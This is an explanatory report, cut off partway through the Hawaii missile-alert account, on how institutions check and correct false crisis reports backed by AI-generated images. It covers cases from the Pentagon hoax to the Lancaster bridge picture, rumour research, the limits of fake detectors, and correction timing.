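# Institutional response to AI-generated false crisis events

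## What a false crisis event is and how crisis rumours form

A false crisis event is an emergency that did not happen but that people report and act on as if it had, such as an explosion, an attack, a bridge collapse or a dam burst. A forged message or a hacked news account can be enough to start one. In recent years the apparent proof has often been a picture or video made with generative AI, software that produces images, sound or text from a written description. Governments, online platforms, news organisations and the companies that supply AI tools all have a role in checking and correcting such reports, and they usually have to start before anyone knows whether a report is true. Most of the research they can draw on is older than these tools and concerns rumours, which are unverified claims, true or false, that people pass on to make sense of an uncertain or threatening situation.

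### The Pentagon image of 22 May 2023

On a Monday morning in May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter (now X) as a photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon. Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, dates the earliest known tweet to about 8:42 a.m., though ABC News could not confirm that it was the original. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) traces the picture's first appearance to a Facebook account that also posted material linked to the QAnon conspiracy movement. WUSA9 reported that OSINTdefender, a Twitter account that presents itself as a monitor of open-source intelligence, posted the picture just after 9 a.m. The account removed it about an hour later.

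The report began to spread widely soon after ten. The Day's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* reconstructs the next twenty minutes from the posts. At 10:06 the account Walter Bloomberg, which had more than 650,000 followers and no known link to the Bloomberg company, tweeted a one-line report of a large explosion, without a picture. A market-news account with 386,000 followers did the same within the minute, and another with 150,000 followed at 10:08. At 10:11 Bloomberg Feed, also unconnected to the real Bloomberg, posted the claim with the image. It had fewer than 1,000 followers but carried the blue "verified" mark, which by then anyone could buy. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023), an Associated Press article, notes that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated the report to more than three million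 followers. The Indian channel Republic TV then showed the picture on air, citing RT.

Share prices moved in the same minutes. CNN's *'Verified' Twitter accounts share fake image of 'explosion' near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) reports that the Dow Jones index fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and recovered fully by 10:13. The broader S&P 500 went from a gain of 0.02% to a loss of 0.15% at 10:09 and was positive again by 10:11. Marcelo's Associated Press report puts the S&P's dip at 0.3% and adds that gold and US Treasury bonds briefly rose. A tweet by a financial newsletter, the Kobeissi Letter, reproduced by WSB-TV (2023), gave a far larger figure, a "$500 billion" swing. It assumes a 30-point fall in the S&P, which would be about 0.7% with the index then near 4,200, more than double the Associated Press figure.

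Nate Hiner, the communications captain for the fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon is located, took his first call about the report at 10:10. He concluded within about five minutes that it was false, then contacted spokesmen at the Defense Department and the Pentagon police. At 10:24 Walter Bloomberg relayed a Pentagon spokesperson's statement that there had been no explosion, and at 10:27 the fire department tweeted that there was no incident and no danger to the public. These were the first official denials, meaning corrections from a government body or the organisation the report is about. The fire department's tweet had 78,000 views by 4 p.m., while Walter Bloomberg's original post had passed 730,000 before 2 p.m.

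The market began to fall as text-only headlines went out, and Bloomberg Feed posted the picture only after the S&P had reached the low that CNN reported. Both indices had recovered more than ten minutes before the first official denial. This sequence does not fit the usual summary, in which an AI image moved the market and officials calmed it. Adam Kobeissi, the newsletter's editor, told the Associated Press that trading programs trade on headlines within milliseconds. That would fit the timing of the fall, although none of these reports traces the trades. The Los Angeles Times credits the rebound to news that the image was a hoax. If so, the news came from other users. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, was among those who raised doubts before officials did. He pointed out that the fence in the picture melted into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had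 posted images or a first-hand account.

### Telling a false crisis event from its neighbours

The Pentagon case meets every part of the definition. No emergency occurred, accounts with large audiences and a television channel reported one, and investors apparently acted on the reports. The definition does not require AI. Experts judged from visual flaws that the picture was probably AI-generated, but nobody has identified its maker, and the case would still qualify if someone had pasted the smoke in by hand. Three other things can be mistaken for a false crisis event.

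| Kind | Did an emergency happen? | What is false | Example | What a correction has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False crisis event | No | The event | Pentagon, 2023 | Nothing happened |
| False alarm | No | A warning from an official channel | Missile alert to phones in Hawaii, 2018 | The warning was an error and there is no danger |
| Fabricated evidence of a real event | Yes | The image, video or audio | Riyadh tower video, 2026 | The event is real and the file is not |
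| Misleading claim about a real crisis | Yes | Its scale, cause or details | Reports of mass violence after Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | The crisis is real and the detail is wrong |

A false alarm can make people flee, just as a false crisis event can, but it comes from an institution. That institution can check what it sent and controls the channel that reached the public, advantages that Hiner did not have. The Katrina reports show that officials can also start misleading claims. According to DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, news media reported anarchy, rapes and killings in New Orleans as fact on the word of the mayor and the police chief, whose statements later proved unsubstantiated.

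A video from December 2025 is a test case for the first row. A post on X on 22 December claimed that a cruise ship had struck a bridge in Norway a day after the bridge opened, that hundreds of cars had fallen and that the number of victims was unknown. Malashenko (2025), in *Video Does NOT Show Real Ship Colliding With Bridge In Norway*, found no news coverage, although such a disaster would have been reported worldwide. The clip also had visible faults, with the bridge rippling like rubber when the ship hit it and a trailer driving along with no tractor in front. No such collision had happened, but Abo Marq (2025), in *AI-Generated Video of Norway Bridge Collapse Reaches Millions Online*, reports that the video drew millions of views.

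It is less clear whether anyone acted on the clip. The fact-checkers recorded people sharing it, but no closed roads, emergency calls or cancelled sailings. Sharing news of a disaster is a kind of action, so the clip qualifies as a false crisis event, but a mild one. For responders, what people do after seeing a report matters more than how many people see it. A report that sends people onto the roads or starts a bank run needs an answer within minutes, while a spectacular clip about a distant bridge may need little more than a fact-check.

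In Riyadh, by contrast, an AI-made or AI-edited video followed a real attack. A powerful blast woke the Saudi capital in the early hours of 19 November 2026. Hours later, the authorities confirmed that an attack by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, had damaged several floors of a tower and two neighbouring buildings without causing casualties. AFP's *Saudi Arabia confirms Houthi attack damaged Riyadh's tallest building* (2026) identifies the tower as the headquarters of the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The same day, a user in X's Portuguese-speaking community posted a video of the damaged tower. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) found an invisible watermark from Google's tools in the file, marking it as "made or edited with Google AI". A second detector gave a 99.4% probability that the video contained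 AI content.

The person who posted the clip had asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the attack was confirmed or the clip was AI-generated. Both were true, so a reply of "fake" would have been right about the video but wrong about the danger in Riyadh. Newsrooms make the reverse mistake when they assume footage is authentic because the event happened. After a bridge under construction collapsed in Jiangsu, China, on 2 February 2026 and killed five people, a local television station in Inner Mongolia used a clip that appeared to show the collapse in a news segment, then later deleted its post. Annie Lab's *Viral video of bridge collapse in Jiangsu province likely AI-generated* (2026) concluded that the clip was probably AI-generated from an old photograph of the construction site.

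### Importance, ambiguity and the demand for news

Why do people pass on such reports before they know? Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists who worried about the effect of rumours on wartime morale, gave the field its most quoted rule in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947):

R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because the two factors multiply, rumour needs both. It does not spread when the subject is unimportant or when everyone already has the facts. The rule is useful in practice because institutions can reduce a. A fire department cannot make an explosion at the Pentagon unimportant, but it can reduce the ambiguity by saying where its crews are and what they have found.

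The rule has little evidence to support it as a measurement. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, without data on rumours, and later researchers found importance hard to measure. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his encyclopedia article *Rumor*, accepts that the formula names the right variables but says that the exact relationship "has never been demonstrated". Some support comes from Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*. At a girls' school where the principal had abruptly removed four pupils from class, they planted a rumour linking the removals to some missing examinations. None of the pupils knew the reason for the removals, and the rumour spread far more and prompted far more speculation when the issue was important than when it was relatively unimportant. This result supports a role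 for i when a is high, but it does not show that the two multiply, so the formula should not be used for calculations.

The same experiment found no distortion of the planted rumour, but in laboratory chains, where each person repeats the story to the next, messages grow shorter and less accurate. The school experiment is probably the better guide to platforms where a repost is an exact copy. The Pentagon headlines of 10:06 and 10:08 were almost identical, so one correction could have addressed them all.

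Shibutani argues that when people want more news than trusted channels provide, they pool what they have seen and heard and settle on the version that seems most plausible. On this view, rumour is a form of group problem-solving, and often honest. American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules*, which applies Allport and Postman's rule to online rumours, recounts how residents of Bellingham, in Washington state, found small pits in their car windscreens in 1954. Some blamed teenagers with BB guns, others sand fleas, cosmic rays or fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. People in nearby towns then inspected their own windscreens and found pits too, and within a week the reports had reached the Seattle area, 145 kilometres away. By checking the story in good faith, these people helped it spread.

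Rumours can also become more accurate as they spread. Shibutani cites a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific in which many did, because men in danger tried to check what they heard, dropped details that officials had denied and stopped listening to unreliable comrades. Waters and the other doubters did something similar with the Pentagon image. But Shibutani concluded from his case studies that people become less critical as excitement rises. In a catastrophe, strangers start passing news to one another, and people act on reports they would otherwise question. In one false crisis event that involved no picture, a rumour that a dam was about to break sent the people of Port Jervis, New York, streaming out of town a week after the floods of 1955. Some residents took it upon themselves to warn anyone in earshot.

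If Shibutani is right, while an institution silently checks what happened, people keep working out their own answer from whatever information they have. A responder can improve that information early, even if it can only confirm that no ambulance has gone out.

*How idle is idle talk*, a review of a hundred years of rumour research, challenges the idea that rumour fills a vacuum, arguing that the people talking often develop the ambiguity themselves. The Pentagon image fits this criticism better than it fits the older theory. The Port Jervis rumour grew out of a flood, but in Arlington nothing unexplained had happened until somebody published a picture, so the forgery supplied both the threat and the uncertainty. An agency that watches for dangerous situations will therefore get no warning of a fabricated one. It will learn of the event from the rumour, as Hiner did from a telephone call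 during a meeting.

### Fear, hope, blame and trust

Explaining rumours by importance and ambiguity leaves out what people feel. In 1944, Robert Knapp sorted a large collection of American wartime rumours into wish rumours, which report something hoped for, dread rumours, which report something feared, and wedge-driving rumours, which disparage another group. *World War II rumor clinics helped America battle wild gossip* reports that of 1,000 rumours from the summer of 1942, 65.9% were wedge-driving, 25.4% expressed fear and 2% expressed wishes. Knapp's material came from a newspaper column and from magazines that gathered rumours, so such proportions reflect what reached the collectors as well as what people were saying.

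A false crisis event normally begins as a dread rumour, and people first want to know whether they are in danger. As the rumour spreads, it can also come to include an accusation. On 11 September 2014, residents near Centerville, Louisiana, received text messages falsely reporting an explosion at a chemical plant, and other reports claimed that the militant group ISIS had taken responsibility. Responders then have to answer both the false report and the false accusation. Wish rumours, such as a false report that the danger has passed, are rarer in crises but could do more harm than a false report of danger, because people may stop protecting themselves.

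DiFonzo and Bordia combine these ideas. They define a rumour as an unverified statement that circulates in ambiguous or threatening situations because people find it useful, both for making sense of what is going on and for managing the threat. The need to manage a threat explains why people share reports they only half believe. Someone who hears that a dam is about to burst can leave town. If the report is false, they lose an afternoon, but if it is true, staying could kill them. Waiting for confirmation would expose them to a risk that the person telling them to wait may not share.

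An announcement that leaves the main questions open does little to explain the event or address the threat. DiFonzo and Bordia give the example of a General Motors plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, whose workers learned in the 1990s that it would close, but not why, when or how. Rumours followed that it would stay open to build another model, or that a Japanese company would take it over. The Arlington tweet addressed both the event and the threat in two sentences, by denying any explosion and telling the public it was safe.

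Some experimental evidence supports anxiety as a separate cause of rumour spreading. In one test, students waited to retake an examination orally. Half of them watched a classmate fail, while the others looked over easy sample questions. The anxious students repeated rumours more eagerly, and across the experiment rumours that raised anxiety spread as readily as those that lowered it. Failing an examination is too different from a bombing for responders to rely on the size of the effect, but its direction agrees with the disaster cases.

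Distrust can encourage rumour by making a situation ambiguous. DiFonzo and Bordia, following Shibutani, count a situation as undefined both when information is missing and when people have information but do not believe its source. Citizens of the Soviet bloc, for example, had newspapers but still relied on rumour. Even a prompt and accurate official denial may therefore fail to weaken a rumour among people who distrust the speaker.

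Ambiguity is the part of these theories that applies least well to AI-generated events. A convincing picture makes the evidence seem clearer, so on a literal reading of Allport and Postman, a better forgery should produce less rumour. It is more likely that viewers who trust the picture think they are passing on news, and so drop the hedges that usually accompany a rumour ("I heard that..."). Shibutani's account explains this more easily, since a picture is one more thing that makes a version of events plausible. Neither account covers the traders of 10:06, because a program that sells on a headline feels no anxiety and doesn't discuss the news with anyone.

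### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the image generators available on 1 October 2026. Almost every feature it lists could help a forger avoid one of the faults that exposed the Pentagon picture as fake. The building did not look like the Pentagon, but several current generators retrieve reference material from the web, so a real landmark or street sign can appear in an invented scene. The fence and the barriers ran together, which a user can now fix through conversation while keeping the rest of the image. Waters also noticed that nobody else had posted a picture. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps up to five characters consistent across outputs, so one person could now supply several views that seem to confirm each other.

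Cheaper, faster versions of these models also let a forger make many attempts and keep the best. People can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, outside any provider's moderation. Wu and colleagues take these capabilities from the companies' documentation and infer the dangers from them. They do not report a rate of misuse, and they warn that one cannot be calculated from case reports. So although false crisis events seem likely to have become more frequent, this is unproven.

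A false crisis video can circulate in many versions. In July 2026, Lead Stories' *AI Cruise Ship Disaster Videos Show A Leaky Version Of The Truth* (2026) described a group of sinking-ship clips, some showing a capsized modern liner, others a vessel like the Titanic or crowds watching from the shore. Anand's *AI Video Shared as Real Visuals of Bridge Collapsing in Indonesia's Bali* covered a clip similar to the Norwegian one, but with a wooden bridge and supposedly 30 to 40 dead tourists. Debunking one video doesn't address the next version, which is a reason to correct the claim about the event as well.

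Some of these creators disclose that their videos are AI-generated. One of the ship clips carried TikTok's notice that its creator had labelled it AI-generated, next to the tag "#news". Wu and colleagues report that authorities in Chongqing, China, detained the publisher of an invented bridge collapse even though the post had an AI label. The label was accurate, but residents could not tell from it whether the bridge had collapsed.

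Fakes have become more realistic, but realism explains less of the harm than that progress suggests. Wu and colleagues point to the sender's apparent authority, the familiar format and the urgency of the demand, any of which can make a poor image convincing. Renee DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, made the same point about the Pentagon picture on the day it spread. She said anyone who knew Photoshop could have made it, perhaps better, and the deeper problem was that Twitter's signs of a trustworthy account had become meaningless. Ten years earlier, on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's real Twitter account, a trusted source, to post a line of text falsely reporting two explosions at the White House and an injured president. *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015) puts the loss in share values at $136 billion in three minutes.

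Crisis rumours also still use old footage, often alongside AI-generated material. The Jiangsu clip probably began as a genuine photograph of the bridge. AAP FactCheck's *Viral video of distressed cruise ship* analysed a film in which an AI-generated wave swamps passengers who stand in sunshine and do not react. Other shots in the film appear to show a real ship stranded off Norway in 2019 and the helicopter that lifted people from it. An AI detector would flag the wave but not the helicopter footage, which is authentic but shows a different emergency.

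## Checking the event and checking the image

A crisis report that arrives with a picture raises two questions, whether the event happened and whether the file is authentic, meaning an unaltered recording of a real scene. Verification means establishing from independent evidence whether the reported event took place, so it answers only the first question. People often start on the second, because the file is already on their screen and the bridge may be hundreds of kilometres away. This is risky because authentic footage can come from a different emergency, as the helicopter footage in the cruise-ship film did.

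| | The file is authentic | The file is fake or altered |
|---|---|---|
| **The event happened** | Ordinary eyewitness footage | Riyadh tower video, 2026 |
| **The event did not happen** | Old rescue footage presented as a new emergency | Lancaster bridge picture, 2025 |

Treating "authentic" as "true" and "fake" as "false" gives the right answer in two of these cells and the wrong answer in the other two. Knowing whether the event happened is more useful than knowing whether the image is authentic. If the bridge is standing, a picture of it in ruins is misleading no matter who made it or how. If the bridge has fallen, the picture may still be a forgery, but the people who have to close the road can check that later.

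The same distinction applies to text. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a study of software that tries to detect AI-written disaster posts, notes that a person can post a false rumour and an AI system can accurately restate an official warning. A real victim may also use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar.

### The Lancaster bridge picture

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in north-west England. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) notes that nobody reported any damage from it. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail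 infrastructure, became aware of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. The line fully reopened at about 02:00. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, some as far away as Scotland.

Engineers found the bridge intact that night, so Network Rail could reopen the line without knowing how the picture was made. Two weeks after the earthquake, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) still described the picture's origin as unverified and AI generation as suspected. The OECD's incident monitor, in *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), classes the case as an AI incident because it caused real disruption, even though the bridge was undamaged.

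Checking the image first would have been slower and proved less. The BBC put the picture through a chatbot, which pointed to signs of AI generation, but it also sent a reporter to the bridge. Naomi Owusu, who runs the live-publishing company Tickaroo, listed several visual clues, including unnaturally intense lighting, fallen stones that looked too fresh, a missing metal fence, and a nearby house that seemed to be in the wrong place. She added that none of these proved the picture fake on its own. Even firm proof of forgery would only have returned Network Rail to what it knew before the picture appeared, which was that there had been an earthquake and nobody had reported damage. That might have been enough to restart the trains, but firm proof was not available at half past midnight.

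Lord Hendy, a transport minister, described the response in a written parliamentary answer, *Railways* (Hendy, 2025). Network Rail treated the picture as it would any unconfirmed report, such as a telephone call from a member of the public. Under its established procedure, response teams caution or stop trains and send staff to inspect, while other staff check the report against drivers' observations, CCTV and structural monitoring systems. Hendy does not say which of these sources covered Carlisle Bridge. The line stayed shut for ninety minutes, so the remote checks probably could not confirm the bridge was safe without an inspection.

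Owusu argued for a clear process for checking such pictures "before action is taken", since otherwise lines close for no reason. In his answer, Hendy described acting and checking at the same time, which is better for a railway bridge. Let p be the chance that the bridge is damaged, L the loss if a train crosses a damaged bridge, and C the loss from stopping traffic until someone has looked. Stopping is worthwhile whenever p × L is greater than C. If L is ten thousand times C, a chance of more than one in ten thousand justifies the stoppage, so the railway can act on a report it thinks is probably false while withholding judgement in public.

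The weakness of this rule is that anyone with an image generator can trigger it. The Lancaster hoax caused the railway little disruption because of the hour. Tony Miles, a railway expert, told the BBC that the line was carrying mainly freight and sleeper trains, and that sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time. The same picture during the morning rush would have caused far more disruption, and a series of them would have caused even more. Quicker checks lower C without exposing anyone to a damaged bridge. In Queensland in August 2025, a picture of a collapsed bridge again followed a real earthquake. Wise (2025) reports in *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake* that a flood-monitoring webcam showed the bridge still standing, which the local council and a state agency confirmed.

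A webcam can show that a bridge hasn't collapsed, but a support may still be cracked. After a real earthquake, a railway needs to confirm that the bridge is safe to use, which takes longer than showing that the picture is false.

### What makes sources independent

The maker of the Lancaster picture supplied a single image. Eleven years earlier, the people behind the Columbian Chemicals hoax also supplied the confirmation.

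The hoax began with text messages on 11 September 2014 about a chemical release at a plant near Centerville, Louisiana. Anyone who searched for more information would have found fabricated evidence of an attack. In Borthwick's *Media Hacking* (2015), the data scientist Gilad Lotan describes a fake Wikipedia page that came up first in a Google search. It linked to a video of a television screen showing a smoking building and ISIS fighters. A Facebook page for an invented outlet, Louisiana News, had been posting ordinary news since 22 August to build up a history. It then announced that ISIS had claimed the attack. Tweets arrived at up to one a second, some with a doctored CNN front page.

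In an interview for Milwaukee Public Media's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015), the reporter Adrian Chen said that dozens of accounts posing as ordinary Americans had aimed hundreds of tweets at journalists and politicians. He traced the operation to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg. According to Propaganda Critic, a website about propaganda techniques, the text message told people to "check local media", but the hoaxers had cloned local news sites. A careful resident who followed that advice could have found half a dozen sources that agreed because the hoaxers had created them all.

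Two sources are independent if, when the report is false, a mistake or lie in one does not make the same mistake or lie more likely in the other. If a report is ten times as likely to appear when there has been an explosion as when there has not, one such report multiplies the odds of an explosion by 10. Three independent reports multiply them by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. Three reports from accounts controlled by one person still multiply them only by 10, because the second and third would have followed the first whether or not there had been an explosion.

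Two sources are independent only if each has its own access to the event and nobody controls both. The Pentagon reports of 2023 failed the first requirement without any conspiracy, because RT and Republic TV only repeated a story already in circulation and added nothing to the original posts. The Louisiana sources failed the second requirement. Network Rail's drivers, cameras and sensors would meet both, since each detects the state of the line separately and a stranger on social media controls none of them.

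Duval Arthur, the emergency director for St. Mary Parish, which includes Centerville, checked with the plant instead of relying on the hoaxers' material. St. Mary Now's *Organization in Russia indictments was linked to 2014 St. Mary alert hoax* reports that he needed about an hour to contact the plant and establish that there had been no release. He later posted a letter from the company on Facebook. Such a check works only if the responder finds the contact details separately, because a link or number in the alert may lead back to its author. The plant was independent of the hoaxers, but a company with a real leak may also want to deny it. A reading from a fire crew's instruments would have added evidence that didn't depend on the company's word.

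Lotan's analysis suggests one way to test online witnesses. The accounts tweeting about the explosion fell into two groups with almost no connection between them. One was made up of Russian bots, and the other, linked to the New Orleans newspaper the Times-Picayune, was debunking the story. Some of the supposed Americans had joined Twitter on 8 September, three days before the hoax, and many of the tweets came from the same posting tool. Few real users followed the bots, so the story did not spread far.

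An account's age and followers are still worth checking, but the Pentagon picture reached many people through accounts that already had large followings. Pictures of one scene from several angles are also no longer good evidence that several photographers were there.

### How well people and software recognise fakes

Checking the file would still be worth doing early if it were fast and accurate. Liang, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (August 2026), using RA-Bench, a collection of 17,886 short videos. Of these, 1,830 are real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other events that could cause public alarm. The researchers gave the first frame and a written description of each real clip to nine video generators, four open-source and five closed-source commercial services, and asked them to continue the scene.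 They compressed all the videos in the same way and removed the sound so that detectors could not rely on such differences. The commercial providers' safety filters rejected some requests, but the totals imply that only about 410 of the 9,150 requests to these services produced no video.

Liang and colleagues tested three families of detector. The first consists of seven traditional detectors trained to find statistical traces of generation in single frames or in movement. Their standard measure is AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing yields 50%. The seven had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests, but on RA-Bench they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. When the researchers set the detectors to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, the detectors caught on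 average 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

The second family consists of general-purpose AI models that can process video and are asked directly whether a clip is real. The best of the ten, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on real and fake clips) of about 63%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified nearly every clip as real and caught fewer than one fake in twenty. The smallest Qwen model flagged 19.7% of fakes under one form of the question and 97.8% of the same fakes under another.

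The third family, models with extra training in spotting generated video, did best at first. Two versions of a detector called Skyra reached balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 69.5%. But Skyra also received each frame's timestamp, and it was far more likely to call a generated clip fake if the clip ended at exactly five seconds. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers without changing the images, the scores dropped to about 54% and 55%. In Skyra's training data, a clip's ending time had correlated with its label, so the model had probably learned to judge clips by their length.

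People did somewhat better than most of the software. Twenty reviewers, who did not know where any clip came from, recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones, and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, the hardest generator to detect. They also called real footage "generated" in 22.8% of their judgements. Software offers little help with the fakes that fool people. On 633 generated videos that all five of their reviewers had accepted as real, Gemini's balanced accuracy fell to about 55%.

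These tests used clean files, which responders seldom get. To imitate what happens to a video as it passes between platforms, the researchers re-encoded a sample of clips, halved their resolution, cut the frame rate to eight frames per second and added a news-style badge. With all four changes, the share of fakes that the specially trained models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Re-encoding alone lowered it to 29.9%, and adding only the badge to the re-encoded clips lowered it to 14.0%. The badge was unrelated to the scene but made the models more likely to classify the clips as real, much as the doctored CNN page was meant to persuade readers.

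The fakes in RA-Bench are closer to fabricated evidence of a real event than to a false crisis event, because each starts from a frame of genuine crisis footage. Purely invented scenes may be easier for some detectors. In a side test with one generator, the specially trained models caught 70.5% of videos made from text alone, compared with 42.7% of those that began with a real frame. The traditional detectors averaged an AUC of 33.4% on the text-only videos, worse than on the others. But a forger can still begin with an ordinary photograph of an undamaged place, as the maker of the Jiangsu clip probably did. Liang and colleagues call their results a snapshot, and newer detectors may improve on them, though a high score on a public test is weak evidence of improvement because earlier scores predicted so little.

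Text detection has the same problem, and Zhou and Zhan found a cause for part of it. They took 3,000 human posts from nine disasters and made three new versions of each: the original with light AI proofreading, a new AI post based on the same facts, and an emotional rewrite of that AI post. The fifteen ready-made detector set-ups had AUCs between 40% and 52%. One set-up, built for social media, flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones.

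Retraining the last stage of that detector on other disasters raised its overall AUC to 81.7%, but a crude classifier did better at distinguishing original human posts from factual AI posts. Zhou and Zhan built this classifier using only seven surface features, such as a post's length and whether it contained a hashtag. It scored 78.4% on that task, while the retrained detector scored 73.3%. The most useful feature was a stray "RT", the old sign for a retweet. It appeared in 10.8% of the AI posts and in none of the human ones because the researchers had deleted user names that the AI had invented but left the "RT" behind. After they removed such cues and retrained the detector, its score on this task fell to 59.4%.

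These posts came from one fairly small language model, so the exact figures may not hold for others. Zhou and Zhan built the AI posts to preserve the facts in real disaster reports, which raises a more general difficulty. A perfect detector would have flagged all 6,000, and an emergency service that discarded flagged posts would have lost accurate information about casualties and damage.

### Why most flags can be wrong

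Even a much better detector than any of these could mislead a control room, because most footage from a real disaster is probably genuine. The share of flags that are correct depends on the proportion of files that are fake (p), the proportion of fakes the detector catches (r), and the proportion of genuine files it wrongly flags (f).

Share of flags that are correct = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

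Suppose 10,000 clips arrive after an earthquake and 200 of them, or 2%, are fake. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has a reliable figure. The first two rows below use error rates from RA-Bench, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Checker | Fakes caught, of 200 | Genuine clips flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional detectors at their best average (r = 7.5%, f = 5%) | 15 | 490 | 3% |
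| Human reviewers (r = 60.3%, f = 22.8%) | 121 | 2,234 | 5% |
| A very good detector (r = 95%, f = 5%) | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| The same detector with fewer false flags (r = 95%, f = 0.2%) | 190 | 20 | 91% |

The detector in the third row would classify 95% of all clips correctly, but 72% of the clips it flagged would be genuine, and some of those might show people who need rescuing. To make its flags trustworthy, the developers would have to cut its false-flag rate by a factor of about 25, but catching more fakes would barely help. Watermarks and other provenance data can identify AI-generated files with few false flags, but only when the files carry them.

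The result also depends heavily on p. If half of the clips were fake, 95% of the third detector's flags would be correct. After a real earthquake p may be very low, but if somebody invented the earthquake, every clip said to show it is fake or footage of something else. A responder therefore needs some idea of whether the event happened before they can learn much from a detector's output.

Image checks therefore have a modest but useful role in helping to decide which reports to examine first and, later, to explain to the public why a picture was misleading. Comparing the picture with the location is often more productive than searching the picture for signs of AI. Anyone with a recent photograph of the area could have looked for clues such as Owusu's missing fence and misplaced house.

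### How long an event check takes

A reported explosion at a well-known building is among the easiest events to check. Hiner needed about five minutes to conclude that nothing had happened at the Pentagon. The place was fixed and busy, and an explosion there would have brought emergency calls and been visible to many people. In such a place, the lack of any sign is strong evidence that nothing happened. A reported bridge collapse is similarly easy to check if there is a camera nearby or a crew on the road. The check can take as long as it did in Lancaster at night, or when the report describes damage rather than collapse.

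A reported strike on a remote site lacks most of these advantages. Responders may be unable to reach any witnesses, and a lack of other reports is weak evidence against a strike where few people would have noticed one. The armed forces that know what happened may have reasons to hide it. Satellite images can settle whether a building still stands, but only once a satellite has passed over in suitable conditions and if there is a recent earlier image for comparison.

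Contamination is also difficult to check because people often cannot see it. Arthur needed only an hour because the Louisiana message named a plant whose staff could say whether anything had escaped. If the rumour is that somebody has poisoned a city's water, there is no such person to call. Technicians have to take samples and wait for results, and a clean sample rules out only the substances they tested for at the places they sampled.

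Even a visible failure, such as a power cut or a frozen payment system, may not confirm a cyberattack. An intruder or a faulty update can cause it, and the operator may need days to find out which. An intruder may also have altered the logs and sensor readings the operator normally relies on, so internal systems may no longer count as independent sources even when they agree.

Responders can still check parts of such a claim early on. They can find out whether the lights are on in the district that has supposedly lost power, or ask hospitals whether they are admitting people with symptoms of poisoning. If hospitals are seeing no such patients, that is good evidence against a fast-acting poison in the water, but only weak evidence against a slow-acting one.

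## Correction speed

An engineer can know that a bridge is standing while drivers avoid it for another hour because nobody has told them. Checking the event therefore takes up only part of the correction delay, which is the time from the first appearance of a false report to the moment a correction reaches those who saw it. The delay is the sum of five parts:

D = n + v + a + p + r

- Noticing (n) lasts until somebody who can respond learns of the report.
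- Verifying (v) lasts until they know that the event did not happen.
- Authorising (a) lasts until someone with the power to issue a correction has decided to do so and has settled its form and channel.
- Publishing (p) covers writing the correction and sending it.
- Reaching (r) lasts until the people who saw the false report see the correction.

Adding up the time for each stage assumes that each begins when the previous one ends. An agency that drafts its correction while it is still checking can be quicker. The time a correction takes to reach people also varies, and some never see it, so accounts of real cases tend to measure only until the correction goes out.

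### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency told people to take shelter immediately and said this was not a drill. No missile had been launched. Although this was a false alarm rather than a false crisis event, investigators later reconstructed the response almost minute by minute, and their timeline shows what delayed the correction.

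In *Remarks of James Wiley* (2018), a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and telephone regulator, explains how Hawaii's false missile alert went out. The night supervisor at the state's emergency agency had decided to run an unannounced drill during the change of shift. At 8:05 the supervisor played the day shift a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but had the script of a real alert in between. The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing "this is not a drill" and missing the rest. The officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation. FCC investigators could not test this account because the officer refused to speak to them.

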